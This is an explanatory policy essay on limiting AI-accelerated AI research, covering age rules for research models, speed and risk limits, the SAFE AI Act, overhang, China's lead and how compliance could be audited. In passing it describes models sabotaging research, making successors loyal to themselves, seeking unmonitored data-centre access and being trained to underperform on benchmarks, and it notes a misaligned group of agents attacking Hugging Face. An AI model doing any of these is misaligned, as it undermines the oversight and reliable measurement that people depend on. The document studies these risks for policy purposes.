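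A sixfold gap in time horizons does not make research six times slower. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, so the best model it may use for research is usually two generations behind its newest. If each generation makes research labour 1.5 times as productive, the rule cuts the developer's effective labour by a factor of 2.25, and in the square-root case its research runs at two thirds of the speed it would otherwise reach. Research runs at half speed if each generation doubles productivity, and at a quarter if each generation quadruples it.

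The wait also limits how quickly the loop can feed on itself. In the simple model, research labour becomes

L = H + A(nine months ago) × M / c

H still stands for the human researchers and the second term for the AI workforce, which now depends on old software. A discovery made today can't add to the AI workforce for nine months, however fast research is going. In an earlier calculation, progress became ten times faster after 17 months of fully automated research. Under this rule, all the agents working in the first nine of those months would be models from before the period began.

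Developers could still use some of today's software progress to run old models more cheaply or give them better tools. The rule would have to treat an old model that is trained further as a new one, or a developer could keep the original date and replace almost everything else. For the first nine months after the rule begins, the permitted models would keep improving at the old pace, because developers will already have trained them.

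The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to compare the age rule with minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. Under the age rule, progress was faster while AI was relatively weak and slower once it became more capable. This partly fixes the main fault the project found in its compute shares, which add most of their delay too early. The rule also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

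The project says it has not examined limits on research use as closely as its main recommendations. Its forecasts of how much AI speeds up research have also changed a lot. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the expected date for fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expected less of a speed-up before that point. If the lower estimate is right, an age rule would slow developers only a little until agents could do nearly all the coding.

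### Which uses count as research?

A ceiling or a minimum age applies only to research, so developers could use their newest models for everything else. Enforcing either rule means distinguishing research from other uses. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors examine what a model is doing and decide whether it is conducting or assisting AI research. The project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error.

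Two of Anthropic's own examples show how hard it can be to tell AI research from other work. The 800 API fixes were probably work on a product for customers. In another case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, saving an engineer two or three days. That clearly helped research. Both jobs were debugging, and an auditor who saw only the requests might not be able to tell which one was for research.

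Anthropic has already tried sorting requests by topic. Claude Fable 5 passes certain tasks in frontier AI development to a weaker model. Anthropic's examples are training infrastructure, chip design and kernel development (writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips). Anthropic first made the switch without telling users. After an outcry, it apologised and made the switch visible, Willison reports. The list is narrow, so it doesn't affect most customers, but it would also be a weak limit on a frontier developer, whose agents could still plan experiments, summarise results and write ordinary code for the research team.

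A line around systems would be easier to draw than one around topics. A developer could let its newest model do the accounts, answer customers and draft contracts, but give it no access to research code, experimental results or the computers that run experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest listing what AI systems are permitted to do, and an auditor could check those lists against the access logs. A researcher could still describe a problem to the office model and copy out the answer, but this would be much slower than letting thousands of agents work directly on the code, so some of it would not matter much. A maximum share would need the same line, because the developer would have to know which tasks to count.

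### Safety work and other useful science

Any of these limits would also slow safety research unless the law exempted it. In a project Anthropic published in April, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. But it would be a pity to lose such help in a period meant to give safety research more time.

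An exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse if developers could apply that label to any project. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting the exemption to the compute that a developer has set aside for published safety work, where the duty to publish already discourages abuse. The newest models could help with research on that compute, and the developer would do no safety research on the rest of its chips. Monitoring would need a separate exemption, because developers can't publish everything it reveals and would not want to use an old model to monitor a much more capable one.

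Other sciences should lose less, as long as the rule binds only frontier developers' research on general-purpose AI. A biologist could still use a new model to design drugs on the day the model was released, though later models would arrive more slowly. Other sciences would lose much more if the rule covered everyone who trains a model, since many laboratories now build their own models to predict how proteins fold or materials behave.

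A limit that is too broad can hinder legitimate work, as Anthropic's biology safeguards show. They redirect a large fraction of requests about virology, toxicology and drug design to a weaker model, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. The company therefore advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable 5 for now. It accepted this drawback because misuse could be catastrophic, and it says precise filters are not straightforward to build. A limit on research agents has more room for error, because if an auditor wrongly classes a job as AI research, the developer can still do it with a model from nine months ago.

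## Could a rule limit the speed or the risk of progress directly?

The limits described so far all apply to research inputs, meaning the chips, the agents or the models the agents run on. How much any of them would slow progress depends on things nobody has measured well, such as how easily labour replaces experiments. A government could instead limit the speed at which capabilities grow or the risk of a catastrophe, and let each developer decide how to stay within the limit. In the simple model of the loop, the developer would still have to lower labour (L) or experiment compute (K), or weaken the link from better models to research. The regulator would no longer need to know in advance which of these slows progress most, but it would need a trustworthy measure of speed or risk, which may be harder to get.

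### A warning at double speed, danger at triple speed

An early proposal of this kind came from Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a rough research note on what developers should add to their own safety policies. It compares software progress with its speed from 2020 to 2023. Suppose that in those years a developer halved the compute it needed to train a model of a given ability every 12 months. The levels would then be:

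| Speed of software progress | Compute needed halves every | Compute needed after one year | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 to 2023 | 12 months | A half | None |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | A quarter | Pause, unless strong protections are in place |
| Three times as fast | 4 months | An eighth | Treat the AI that made this possible as very dangerous |

Davidson compares the last row to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without extra training compute. He thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of research tasks to make that possible.

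The warning applies when three years' progress takes 18 months or less and AI is plausibly the cause. The long window makes a lucky run of discoveries less likely to set off the warning. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is less of a worry, and one year's progress in six months is enough. Developers would measure their progress every two months and use staff surveys and randomised trials to work out how much AI had contributed.

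This would fail if progress jumped from normal to triple speed before anyone had measured a doubling. Davidson therefore adds a second warning, based on what a new model can do. A developer might give the model ten research tasks and argue that if it can't complete five of them alone, it won't speed up research much. If it completes five or more, the developer pauses and investigates, perhaps by letting a few employees use the model and measuring how much more they get done.

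A speed limit is one of the protections that would let a developer continue, along with security good enough to stop a state from stealing its models and an outside body that signs off on major decisions. Davidson gives the speed limit somewhat lower priority. The developer works out how fast it could improve its models while its current safety process still worked, and promises not to go faster. When progress speeds up, a developer has to repeat its tests more often and has less time to discover risks nobody thought to test for. Employees may also have too little time to report that the company is breaking its own rules.

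Suppose a developer needs ten weeks to test and secure its models each time their time horizons double. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 16 weeks, the limit would have no effect. If AI cut the doubling time to five weeks, the developer would have to halve its speed. It could raise the limit by doing its safety work faster. This is a useful incentive, but the developer itself would judge whether the faster tests were good enough.

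Davidson allows a developer to break its promise only if keeping it would mean falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". This is sensible, since the world might be less safe if a careful developer fell far behind a reckless one. But if two leading developers each consider the other less cautious, neither has to slow down. A developer may also adopt a new policy with a higher limit. A legal limit on every frontier developer would avoid most of these problems.

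By late 2026, Anthropic may already have passed the warning level. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast overall as before October 2025, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If Cotra is right that software must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall speed, Anthropic was between the second and third rows of the table. The comparison is rough because METR used a later baseline and the acceleration had lasted only about a year. Still, a developer that followed the 2025 proposal would have had to consider a pause.

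### What Anthropic promised and what it asked for

Anthropic has not paused, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for going more slowly. In September 2026, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

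Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for alignment research.

His September plan had three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to host embedded evaluators. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. The third was for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

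On 30 November, Amodei followed this with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Full recursive self-improvement means that models could build better versions of themselves without human guidance. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable. Anthropic would start with a 14-day wait and might lengthen it later.

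This is the minimum-age rule with a much shorter minimum. The formula used earlier for sign-off delays gives a rough estimate of the effect, again assuming a new model every four months and the square-root case.

| Wait before research use | If each model makes labour 1.5 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's pledge) | 2% slower | 3% slower | 6% slower |
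| 60 days | 9% slower | 14% slower | 25% slower |
| 90 days | 14% slower | 22% slower | 37% slower |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. That is a reduction of about 6%, the same as the largest figure in the first row. He also imagines, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks.

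The best argument for a fixed wait is that it would matter more if the loop, in which each model helps build the next, ran much faster. The Straits Times reports Amodei's view that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. A 14-day wait for every model would cap the loop at 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait at about six, and a 90-day wait at four. Anthropic released new versions about every 11 weeks between June and November, or nearly five a year. A 90-day wait would hold the loop slightly below that pace, while a 14-day wait would allow more than five times it. Neither wait would limit how much better each generation could be.

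The pledge also leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. It covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic decides which models do. The 14 days begin when training ends, so the company would need to apply the same rule to versions saved during training. The pledge also wouldn't slow Anthropic down if it would have spent two weeks testing a new model before giving it research work anyway.

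Anthropic's other voluntary step probably has a larger immediate effect. The company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were still not good enough in January. He also said that pausing or stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

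If time horizons would otherwise have kept doubling every 3.6 months and the next model arrives six weeks late, the tasks Anthropic's best model can handle will temporarily be about 23% shorter than they would have been without the delay. In the middle column of the table, 14-day waits would take more than three years to set progress back by six weeks. But older models can continue doing research during the delay, and the chips meant for pretraining can run their experiments, so the delay slows the loop only to the extent that staff and chips are taken off capability research.

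Amodei asked legislators for far more than was in the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Unlike a block under that draft, a waiting period would apply to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone had shown it to be dangerous. In his November essay, Amodei also said that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points, though he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

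### The SAFE AI Act

Two days after the November essay, three members of the House of Representatives released the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (Targeted News Service), short for the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement.

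The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would have the power to limit speed. It could require developers to set and stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to their work on frontier models. It could also require them to keep a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

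The wording is close to Davidson's speed limit, since the developer appears to set a limit and then has to keep to it. But here the government could demand the promise, and the bill's sponsors plan civil penalties for violations. A developer could not excuse itself just by pointing to a less careful rival.

The clause Hashim and colleagues quote gives neither a maximum rate nor an event that would bring one into force. If the final law leaves both to CAISI, officials could set a loose limit at a low alert tier and tighten it at a higher one without going back to Congress. But until they did so, developers would not know what they had to prepare for, and if CAISI never chose a number, the clause would not slow the loop. The sponsors could still change the wording, since they were asking experts for comments when they published their outline in November.

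The start date is a bigger problem than the missing number. CAISI's power to set limits would presumably be among the measures that begin only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate all their research by about 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would begin much sooner, but Jacobs described it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which might not cover a model that only doubled the speed of research.

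The words "or on inputs" are useful because they let CAISI choose what to limit. It could limit capability growth if it had a good way to measure that growth, and otherwise cap research compute. It could also cap compute and adjust the cap whenever capabilities grew faster than planned.

### A risk limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project considers even the speed of progress an imperfect target, because people care about the danger, and a developer might be able to advance quickly and safely or slowly and recklessly. It therefore suggests that a government could eventually limit the risk itself. Several independent assessors, with access close to an employee's, would each estimate the chance that a developer's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The regulator would take a weighted average of the estimates, and the developer would have to keep that average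 below the limit.

Assessors have to look ahead, because an irreversible takeover would leave no chance to correct mistakes. They would need to consider what a developer plans to train and how it would respond if a new model turned out more capable than expected or tried to gain unmonitored access to the developer's data centres.

The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month for each developer as an example. It supposes that at full speed, the 18 months from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts would carry a 75% chance of a takeover. It also supposes that the best the United States could do while staying ahead of China would be to reduce that chance to around 40%. With three frontier developers, each of which has a 99% chance of getting through a month safely, the chance of a takeover over m months is

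risk = 1 − 0.99^(3m)

The combined risk is 40% over 17 months and 42% over the full 18 months, so the project's arithmetic is correct. The calculation assumes that the three developers' risks are independent. If their models always failed together, the combined risk over 17 months would be only about 16%.

The calculation also assumes that a slowdown doesn't lengthen the dangerous period. Elsewhere, the project estimates that the United States could slow down by about a year without losing its lead. If the 18 months became 30 and every developer used its full allowance every month, the total risk would be about 60%. Bringing it back to 40% would require a limit of about 0.57% a month. A limit on total risk would avoid this problem. Each developer could have an allowance of about 16% for the whole period, however long it took, and wouldn't use up more of it by going slowly and safely. The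 monthly limit is easier to enforce, because assessors only have to judge the near future.

A risk limit of 1% a month is very loose by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The 1% limit allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The project thinks developers might still find 1% very hard to achieve.

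The attraction of a risk limit is that a developer can go faster by using safer methods. Suppose the limit is 1% a month, and the developer's current methods carry a 4% monthly risk at full speed. If risk falls in proportion to speed, it has to run at a quarter of full speed. A safer method might be less efficient and reach only half of full speed, but carry a risk of just 1% a month at that speed. The developer could then double its speed by switching. Under a cap on compute, it would probably keep the more efficient and more dangerous method.

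The AI Futures Project's examples of such methods include using safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, avoiding training that teaches models to hide their reasoning, and restricting how much information AI agents can pass to one another. Developers would also have a reason to agree to use these methods together, since each would lower its own risk. Under the earlier proposal, a developer could also gain speed through safety, but only in steps, with its compute allowance growing when a regulator approves its safety case.

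A risk limit slows the loop only if assessors think the risk is too high. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. If assessors had taken the same view of all the company's work, a risk limit might not have slowed that work in 2026, even though the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Much therefore depends on the assessors, who have no established method for putting a number on the risk. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates. If three equally weighted assessors put the risk at 0.1%, 0.4% and 3%, the average is about 1.2%, and the developer has to slow down even though two of the three put the risk well within the limit. Replacing the third assessor could reverse the decision. The event they are predicting is also hard to define. A late sign of takeover, such as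 a billion deaths, comes after governments have lost the power to respond. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centres, is more useful but vaguer.

Developers would also press the assessors for lower estimates, because a small change could gain them months of progress. METR has already published unwelcome findings about a company that controlled its access, but companies would apply much more pressure over an estimate that determined how fast they could grow. A monthly estimate can also miss slower dangers. It gives developers little reason to do alignment research that will take several years to produce benefits, and it may not count the harm done when a rival steals or copies a model.

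A government could also abuse a risk limit by favouring assessors who gave high estimates for a company it disliked, and the AI Futures Project points out that nobody could prove an assessor's judgement was biased. Abuse of a compute limit is easier to detect because the limit applies to every frontier developer, so it is fairly easy to see if officials let one company exceed it. The project thinks a well-run risk limit would be the best regime in the end, but puts it last in its suggested order because it needs the most preparation. For the lower alert tiers, assessors could begin by publishing numerical estimates without any limit attached, so that others could compare them and see how much they vary.

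### How would a regulator measure speed?

Speed looks easier to measure than risk, but two measures of it disagreed in 2026. As of August, Epoch AI's capabilities index showed no recent acceleration, while Anthropic's own benchmarking did. Part of the difference may arise because a public index doesn't cover models that developers keep for their own use. Such an index could miss an acceleration until months after the faster progress had begun to affect research.

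The newer measurements suggest that progress has sped up, but they differ on how much. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in November was 1.9 times the earlier speed, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Under a legal limit of 1.5 times the earlier speed, Anthropic would have broken the law by the first method and complied by the second. METR's time-horizon figures are closer to the higher estimate, since the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, which is nearly twice as fast.

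Measuring progress over a longer period would make the answer more reliable but delay it. Anthropic's public models gained about one point a month on the Epoch index between February 2025 and mid-2026. If the index can be wrong by two points in either direction for any one model, a true gain of four points over four months could appear as anything from zero to eight, which is useless for enforcing a limit. A true gain of 18 points over 18 months would appear as 14 to 22, a much smaller error relative to the gain, but by then the models would be far more capable. A regulator could use the long period to establish the normal speed, and a shorter one, with a wider margin for error, to decide when to act.

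Developers would also have new reasons to distort the figures. Today, a company gains customers and investors by scoring well on benchmarks. Under a speed limit, it would want its new models to score badly, and could train them to underperform. The AI Futures Project suggests having automated auditors read all of a developer's AI research for signs of such training, and including some private benchmarks, which are harder to game. More subtly, a developer could tune its models to the public benchmarks shortly before the limit began, which would raise the starting score and make later growth look slower than it was.

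Davidson would instead measure software progress by how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Many developers already track this for their training methods, and he would have them also count gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. This measure tracks the feedback loop more closely because it leaves out gains from buying more chips. But outsiders' estimates of software progress range from twofold to sixtyfold a year, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own records. By contrast, independent testers can check a limit on overall capabilities using the finished model.

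Even with a perfect measure, a developer can't choose in advance exactly how capable a model will be. Suppose the limit is one point a month, and four months after its last model a developer finishes one that scores eight points higher. The new model is four months early. The developer can't undo the training, so the practical response is to keep the model out of research and off the market for another four months. The speed limit would then work as an internal freeze of variable length, and the developer would have to protect a model that thieves would have a strong motive to steal.

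To avoid such surprises, a developer could train in smaller steps and test its models partway through, or use less compute than the limit seems to allow. A regulator could help by setting a compute allowance that would probably keep the developer under the limit, then correcting it based on the capability tests, as the AI Futures Project would with its compute shares. The developer would then know before training began how many chips it could use, and a disputed benchmark score would affect its next allowance rather than whether it had broken the law.

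## What could cancel the time gained?

Even a limit that greatly slows research may gain little time. Developers may quickly make up the missed progress once the government lifts the limit. Rivals abroad, who are not bound by it, may catch up, and the government may drop the limit for that reason. Developers may also break it in secret.

### Progress after a limit ends

While a limit lasts, unused potential for progress builds up, which researchers call an overhang. Suppose a government bans training runs above a certain size for six months. Chipmakers keep improving their chips, and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the ban ends, the same money buys a larger run than before, and each computing operation achieves more. Investors may also spend more on a run because they expect a better return. Capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the ban, and part of the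 delay disappears.

felipecalerof argues that delay is worth most in a critical range of capabilities. Below this range, AI is too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. Within it, they can run realistic experiments and use AI to help. Above it, the danger has arrived. Different risks have different ranges, and nobody will know exactly where one begins.

In a hypothetical example, capability is measured in months of normal progress, and the critical range runs from 24 to 36. After a six-month pause, progress runs 25% faster than normal until developers have recovered four of the six months. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

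| Policy | AI enters the range | AI leaves it | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause from the start | Month 26 | Month 38 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause from month 18 | Month 29 | Month 38 | Just under 10 months |
| Half speed from month 18 until AI leaves the range | Month 30 | Month 54 | 24 months |

The early pause shifts the curve by two months but adds no time inside the critical range. The later pause makes things slightly worse, because developers are still catching up as they pass through the range. The long slowdown stretches the curve and doubles the time inside the range. felipecalerof therefore prefers a slowdown that begins before the critical range and lasts until AI has passed through it, though he accepts that a full stop could be better if the danger might appear without warning.

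The long slowdown also builds the largest overhang. By month 54, developers are 18 months behind where they would have been. If a new government dropped the limit in month 42, halfway through the range, and progress then ran at twice its normal speed, AI would spend 15 months in the range instead of 24. That is still better than the early pause, but developers would get through the upper half, where AI is most capable, in three months instead of the normal six.

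The overhang that builds up depends on the kind of limit. A cap on training runs leaves developers free to improve their algorithms and buy chips. A limit on all research compute also slows progress on algorithms, so the overhang is mainly chips. If that limit reserves most chips for serving customers, a developer could move those chips to research as soon as the limit ended, but it would have to turn away paying customers. If a rule allowed only models at least nine months old to do research, research agents could improve by up to nine months' progress in a day when the rule ended.

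The AI Futures Project worries more about overhang under an international agreement that might last for years. Countries could stockpile huge numbers of chips that they had promised not to use for capability research, and if the agreement collapsed, progress could be extremely fast. The project's long-term plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to deter either side from breaking the deal.

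A growing overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that training becomes at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train when the limit began would cost $10 million two years later. Many more companies could afford to break the limit, and they would have more to gain because they could get much further ahead by doing so.

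felipecalerof offers a partial reply to his own argument. If capabilities grow slowly for years, customers and investors will want fewer chips. Chipmakers improve their products largely by making and selling a lot of them, so weaker demand would slow hardware too. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the computing power sold each quarter would grow 98-fold in five years. If weaker demand reduced the rate to twofold, it would grow only 32-fold, and the overhang in chips would be about a third as large.

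This doesn't help with a short pause, because a chipmaker is unlikely to cancel a factory over six months of lower demand. It may not help much with a long one either. Developers are already short of chips, so demand could fall a little and still exceed supply. A rule that moves computing to customers might even increase demand by making AI cheaper. A government can more reliably reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps. It could also hold the limit until progress slows for other reasons, such as physical constraints on the size of a training run.

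### Would China catch up?

The best-known objection to slowing American developers is that Chinese developers would overtake them. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because it would have less new American work to copy.

The estimate implies that a partial slowdown would use up the lead much more slowly than a halt. If Chinese developers need 12 months to close a gap of six months' progress, they move at about half the normal American speed without new American work to copy. The lead then lasts for

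time = lead / (c − v)

Here c is China's speed on its own and v is America's speed under the limit, both as fractions of normal American speed. With a halt, v is zero and the lead lasts a year. If research runs 4.3 times slower, as in the AI Futures Project's example, v is 0.23 and the lead lasts about 22 months. In that time, American developers would fall about 17 months behind where they would have been without the limit, so the slowdown gains more delay than the halt, which gains 12 months. If they worked at half their normal speed or faster, China would never catch up.

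These results depend heavily on c, which nobody has measured. Chinese developers are automating their research too. If c were three quarters instead of a half, the lead would last only eight months under a halt and just under a year under the 4.3-fold slowdown.

Several organisations have measured the American lead over China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, gives Epoch index scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model released five weeks later. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the five-point gap is worth about four months. Adding the five weeks between the releases puts Kimi K3 about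 five and a half months behind.

| Source | How far China trails | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023, from 4 to 14 | General capabilities |
| CAISI, test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | General capabilities |
| CAISI, test of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | General capabilities |
| UK AISI, test of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking |
| SCSP, scores for Kimi K3 | About 5.5 months | General capabilities |

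The newest estimate is slightly longer. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. Such percentages can mislead, because models get similar scores on tests that have become too easy. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on school maths competition problems, against 99.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. On a benchmark of building software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

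The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, argues that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas such as hacking. In September, an American developer reported that a newer model from Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. That five-month gap is within the range the AI Futures Project already assumes. This result also doesn't show that every Chinese model has caught up. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models at hacking.

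Z.ai publishes its models' weights, and anyone can remove their safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee's better argument is that if a capability becomes public five months after an American developer first builds it, an American rule against releasing it protects people for only about five months.

All these tests compare released models, whereas the feedback loop runs on internal ones. If American developers hold back their best models longer than Chinese developers do, their lead in research may be longer than these tests indicate. But a stolen model would wipe out the lead at once, and the Institute for Progress says AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing one. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States further ahead when it matters most.

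### Could the government lengthen the lead?

Preventing distillation might help a great deal. According to SCSP, Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies used roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody has independently verified these allegations. SCSP also warns that a narrowing gap in scores isn't proof of distillation, since Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own.

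The Institute for Progress puts American developers' lead at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that preventing distillation would add about seven more. That estimate may be too high, because it comes from companies that want help against copying. If c stayed at a half, a 15-month lead would let American developers stop for two and a half years.

The institute also wants tighter export controls. It calculates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American developers have only about ten times as much as Chinese ones. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent the most powerful ones through cloud services in other countries. Tighter controls could increase the American advantage to more than a hundredfold, and in the best case all the measures together might extend the lead to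 over two years. The lead would take time to grow, so a government that wanted the extra months for a slowdown would need to act well in advance.

China might also slow down by choice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. This small step delays release, not research, but it suggests that at least one Chinese developer shares some of the same worries. The institute recommended that the two governments use their September dialogue on AI risk to work on shared guidelines and ways to check that each side follows them.

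The AI Futures Project expects that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This would end the limit at a bad moment, because the overhang would be large, AI might be in the middle of the critical range, and both countries would be racing.

### Followers at home

A cap on each company's research compute can also let smaller American developers catch up with larger ones. Suppose the leader uses 60 units of compute a year, a follower uses 30, and the government caps both at 30. The leader's research slows, while the follower carries on as before.

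Competition might benefit customers, but felipecalerof notes that more developers at the frontier make some risks worse. In the earlier example of a risk limit, three developers that each have a 1% monthly chance of causing an AI takeover produce a combined risk of 42% over 18 months. With five developers, it would be about 60%. A cap on the whole industry's research compute would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how to divide the compute, and the current leaders would probably argue for most of it.

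### How developers might break a limit

A developer could evade a limit on research compute by labelling research as customer service, moving it to a related company or generating training data before the limit takes effect.

Small amounts of cheating can matter. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, of which 70,000 must serve customers and only about 10,000 in effect improve its models' capabilities. If it secretly moved 5,000 chips from customers to capability research, it would misreport only 7% of its customer computing but have 50% more computing for that research. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the research would go about 1.4 times as fast.

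An auditor who checked 63 jobs at random, weighted by the computing they used, would have a 99% chance of including at least one of the false ones. The harder part is recognising it. Different checks can confirm different things:

| Check | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute records | How much computing the company logged for each use | False labels and chips left off the records |
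| Embedded auditors | What a job does, which model runs it and whom it benefits | Jobs they don't sample and work at other companies |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception and hidden projects | Exact amounts and anything few people know about |
| Power meters | Whether chips are training a large model or running finished ones | Whether a finished model is working for a customer or for researchers |
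| Rerunning a sample of jobs | Whether the chips ran the job in the records | What the job was for |
| Satellite images and chip sales | Large data centres that nobody declared | What the chips are doing |

Compute records are the natural place to start, because developers already track their computing closely. As a rough test, felipecalerof suggests subtracting the compute that serves customers from the total the company owns, then comparing the remainder with the research compute it declares. This works only if the company reports the customer figure honestly, so an auditor would also need to check that figure against customers' bills. Payments from a related company would need a closer look.

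Embedded auditors can answer the questions about purpose that records leave open. They can read the code, see which model an agent runs on and find out where the results go. For a minimum-age rule, they would also have to check that a supposedly old model hadn't been trained recently. To catch data made in advance, they would need records from before the rule began.

The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to check how a company divides its computing power, provided the penalties are harsh. A large fraud normally needs many people. If 30 employees know about a hidden project and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 79%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 23%. Whistleblowing therefore becomes a less reliable check as a company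 automates its research, which is when a government would most need it.

### What hardware can show

Hardware checks don't depend on anyone's honesty, but none is ready to catch a developer determined to cheat. Power meters are the simplest. Thousands of chips training one model draw a lot of power in coordinated peaks, while chips running finished models usually draw less, and more evenly. Early evidence suggests that training is easy to tell apart from ordinary use if nobody tries to disguise it. A developer could try to do so, though this would probably make training less efficient, and researchers don't yet know how well it would work.

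Power meters could help enforce a cap on training runs, but they could not confirm that a developer had kept its agents out of research. A research agent is a trained model in use, so its power use could look much like that of a model serving customers.

The Institute for Progress describes several more ambitious methods. Better chips could securely report what code they run without revealing trade secrets. An automated system could rerun a small sample of jobs and compare the results with the company's records. A trusted AI inspector could read a company's confidential files, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The company might try to trick the inspector, so the institute would combine several methods and check whether their results agree.

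Today's chips have limited security features of this kind. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer, but they take far too much computing for frontier models. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on checking how others use their AI computing.

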